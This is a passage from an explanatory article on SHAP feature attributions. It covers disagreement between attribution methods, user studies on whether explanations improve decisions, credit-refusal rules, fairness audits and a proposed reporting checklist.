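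Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one explanation has income, debt and age as its top three features, and another has debt, income and repayment history. Two of the three features match, so *feature agreement* is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so *rank agreement* is 0. If the explanations agree about whether debt raised or lowered the score but disagree about income, *sign agreement* is 1/3. *Signed rank agreement* counts only features with the same position and sign in both lists. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features the user selects. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the proportion of feature pairs in the same order.

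They applied these measures to KernelSHAP, LIME and four methods based on gradients, using models for four kinds of data:

- **Criminal risk scores.** The COMPAS data cover 4,937 defendants and seven features. With a neural network, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.
- **Credit.** The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, which have 1,000 applicants and 20 features.
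- **News articles.** For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists.
- **Photographs.** KernelSHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same image regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they relied on KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. Common reasons for preferring a method were its theory or publication date, a match with intuition, and a belief that SHAP and LIME suit tabular data. The paper reports that 86% of responses described resolving disagreements at work by arbitrary rules of thumb or having no way to resolve them. That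 figure matches 12 of the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work, so it is a rough estimate.

### Different questions and inaccurate answers

Estimation error explains little of the disagreement on COMPAS. The dataset has seven features, which form only 128 coalitions, and KernelSHAP evaluated them all. Krishna and colleagues also increased the other methods' sample sizes until the results settled. The methods disagree mainly because they measure different things. For example, model C in the earlier table has a gradient of +1 at 0 and a Shapley share of −1, and both are correct.

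The study used only one version of SHAP, so it doesn't show how much the characteristic function matters. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions, including two fixed baselines, marginal and conditional expectations, and reference inputs chosen for the output they produce. They trained neural networks to predict the shares under each version, so that differences between software packages would not affect the comparison. The rankings were similar whether missing values were drawn together from one data point or separately from several, but the zero baseline gave quite different rankings.

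The differences have been attributed to the characteristic functions, but estimation error must account for some of them. The networks' top feature matched that of a more thorough KernelSHAP calculation in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, 80% for marginal expectations, 63% for conditional expectations and 53% for a version that searches for inputs with a different prediction.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a sensible order for investigating a disagreement between two methods. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then compares their characteristic functions and baselines, and then measures each method's estimation error against a longer run. More computation can remove only the differences that come from estimation error.

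Retraining the model can also change the explanation, because when two features are nearly identical, each run may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking based on a single model can have all three properties it calls faithfulness, stability and completeness. It proposes averaging the attributions over many models, which evens out the credit between interchangeable features. Those averages are more useful for studying the data than for explaining the one model a bank has deployed.

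### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation could still help someone decide when to trust a model, even if it doesn't show how the output responds to changes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this with 37 participants, some professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from four public datasets and one dataset of real financial transactions. Participants saw the model's score either alone or with one of the eight kinds of Shapley explanation, then made a yes-or-no decision.

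None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but some changed how participants felt about their decisions. An odds ratio above 1 means an increase. For accuracy and confidence, the comparison is with no explanation, and for clarity it is with the average explanation:

| Version of SHAP | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
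| Marginal, values drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, values drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

The study can't rule out a modest effect on accuracy. For marginal expectations with values drawn separately, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 1.74 for the odds ratio. Someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation would then be right between 76% and 87% of the time with one.

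Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy could lead analysts to rely too much on the model. The concern is reasonable, although participants may have been underconfident to begin with. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The company had little to gain from a finding that explanations don't improve decisions.

In the same study, common technical measures of explanation quality didn't predict whether people found an explanation clear or felt more confident. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

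One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that people barely read explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own 73%. The AI's advice helped, but these figures include people who saw no explanation, so they don't show that the explanations helped.

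In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in almost 45% of cases. One explanation contained a hidden instruction, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants spent about three times as long on the advice when it came with a SHAP bar chart, and four times as long when it came with a SHAP-based text, as when it came with no explanation.

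Experiments with other kinds of explanation have produced similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), which covers 6,400 decisions, found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. It did affect how often people followed the AI, but accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

Studies of medical staff have mostly measured influence and attitudes rather than whether their decisions were correct. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. An AI suggestion strongly affected their choices, but adding a simple feature-importance explanation had no further effect. How useful the doctors said the explanations were didn't correlate with how much the explanations changed their prescriptions.

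That last finding is a reason to be cautious about surveys. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians reported that they trusted and understood a model more with all three types of explanation tested. But *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding. Even if the positive result is right, greater trust is an improvement only when the model is reliable. To show that explanations help people trust a model appropriately, a study would have to find that people follow correct advice more often and incorrect advice less often, and none of these experiments showed that for SHAP.

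### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders must explain some decisions whether or not the explanations improve them. In the United States, Regulation B entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. For lenders that use a credit scoring system, the regulation's official commentary describes two acceptable methods of choosing those reasons, without prescribing any one method. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, and the other compares them with the average for all applicants.

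In a scoring system that simply adds up points, these differences are marginal Shapley shares with two different reference groups. The choice between them can change the main reason. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for repayment history:

| | Income | Repayment history | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 | |
| Average near the pass mark | 25 | 45 | |
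| Average of all applicants | 40 | 48 | |
| **Share, compared with the pass mark** | −5 | −15 | Repayment history |
| **Share, compared with everyone** | −20 | −18 | Income |

The commentary also requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system scores. This rules out giving a reason based on conditional credit for a feature that the model ignores, but it doesn't specify a characteristic function. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to examine their models' assumptions and limitations. The guidance predates SHAP by six years and doesn't specify how to treat missing features.

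Auditors can also use attributions to look for discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an audit in which a second model tries to guess a person's group, such as their sex, from the Shapley values for the first model's prediction. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently, even if both groups get the same outcomes.

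The result of such an audit can depend entirely on the characteristic function. Suppose a model adds two features, which are always (1, 0) for women and (0, 1) for men, so everyone gets a prediction of 1. If the two groups are the same size, the marginal shares are (0.5, −0.5) for women and (−0.5, 0.5) for men, and the second model can identify everyone's sex from them. The conditional shares are zero for everyone, because knowing either feature leaves the expected prediction at 1, so the same audit would find no difference between women and men. Developers can also build models that produce misleading attributions, which is another reason for an auditor to test a model's behaviour directly.

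### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes feature attributions should report ten items:

1. The model and the output to explain, such as a probability or log-odds
2. What counts as a feature, and any grouping
3. The baseline or reference data
4. The characteristic function
5. How the method samples coalitions
6. Which axioms the method satisfies
7. The amount of computation, random seeds and estimation error
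8. Whether the attributions change when someone randomises the model's parameters or training labels
9. Measures of how closely the attributions follow the model and how stable they are
10. Known problems that may apply

The credit example takes only a paragraph. It describes a tree-based model that predicts the probability of default from 14 features, and whose predictions are explained by exact marginal shares with 1,000 reference inputs. It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

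A report like this would prevent much of the confusion between methods, because readers could see whether two studies had explained the same quantity, defined missing features in the same way and used enough computation. In the credit example, they would know not to interpret the shares as conditional. But they still wouldn't know how much the correlation matters, because the checklist doesn't include results under a second characteristic function. Adding them would show whether a reasonable alternative changes the conclusion.

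The checklist is less useful to someone who wants to act on an explanation. An applicant could read all ten items and still not know whether a higher income would help, because the theorem applies even when the shares are fully documented. No item requires a test with users, and the technical measures in item 9 are of a kind that did not predict clarity or confidence in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' experiment. A lender that offers attributions as advice should also change the relevant features, rerun the model and report what happens to the decision.
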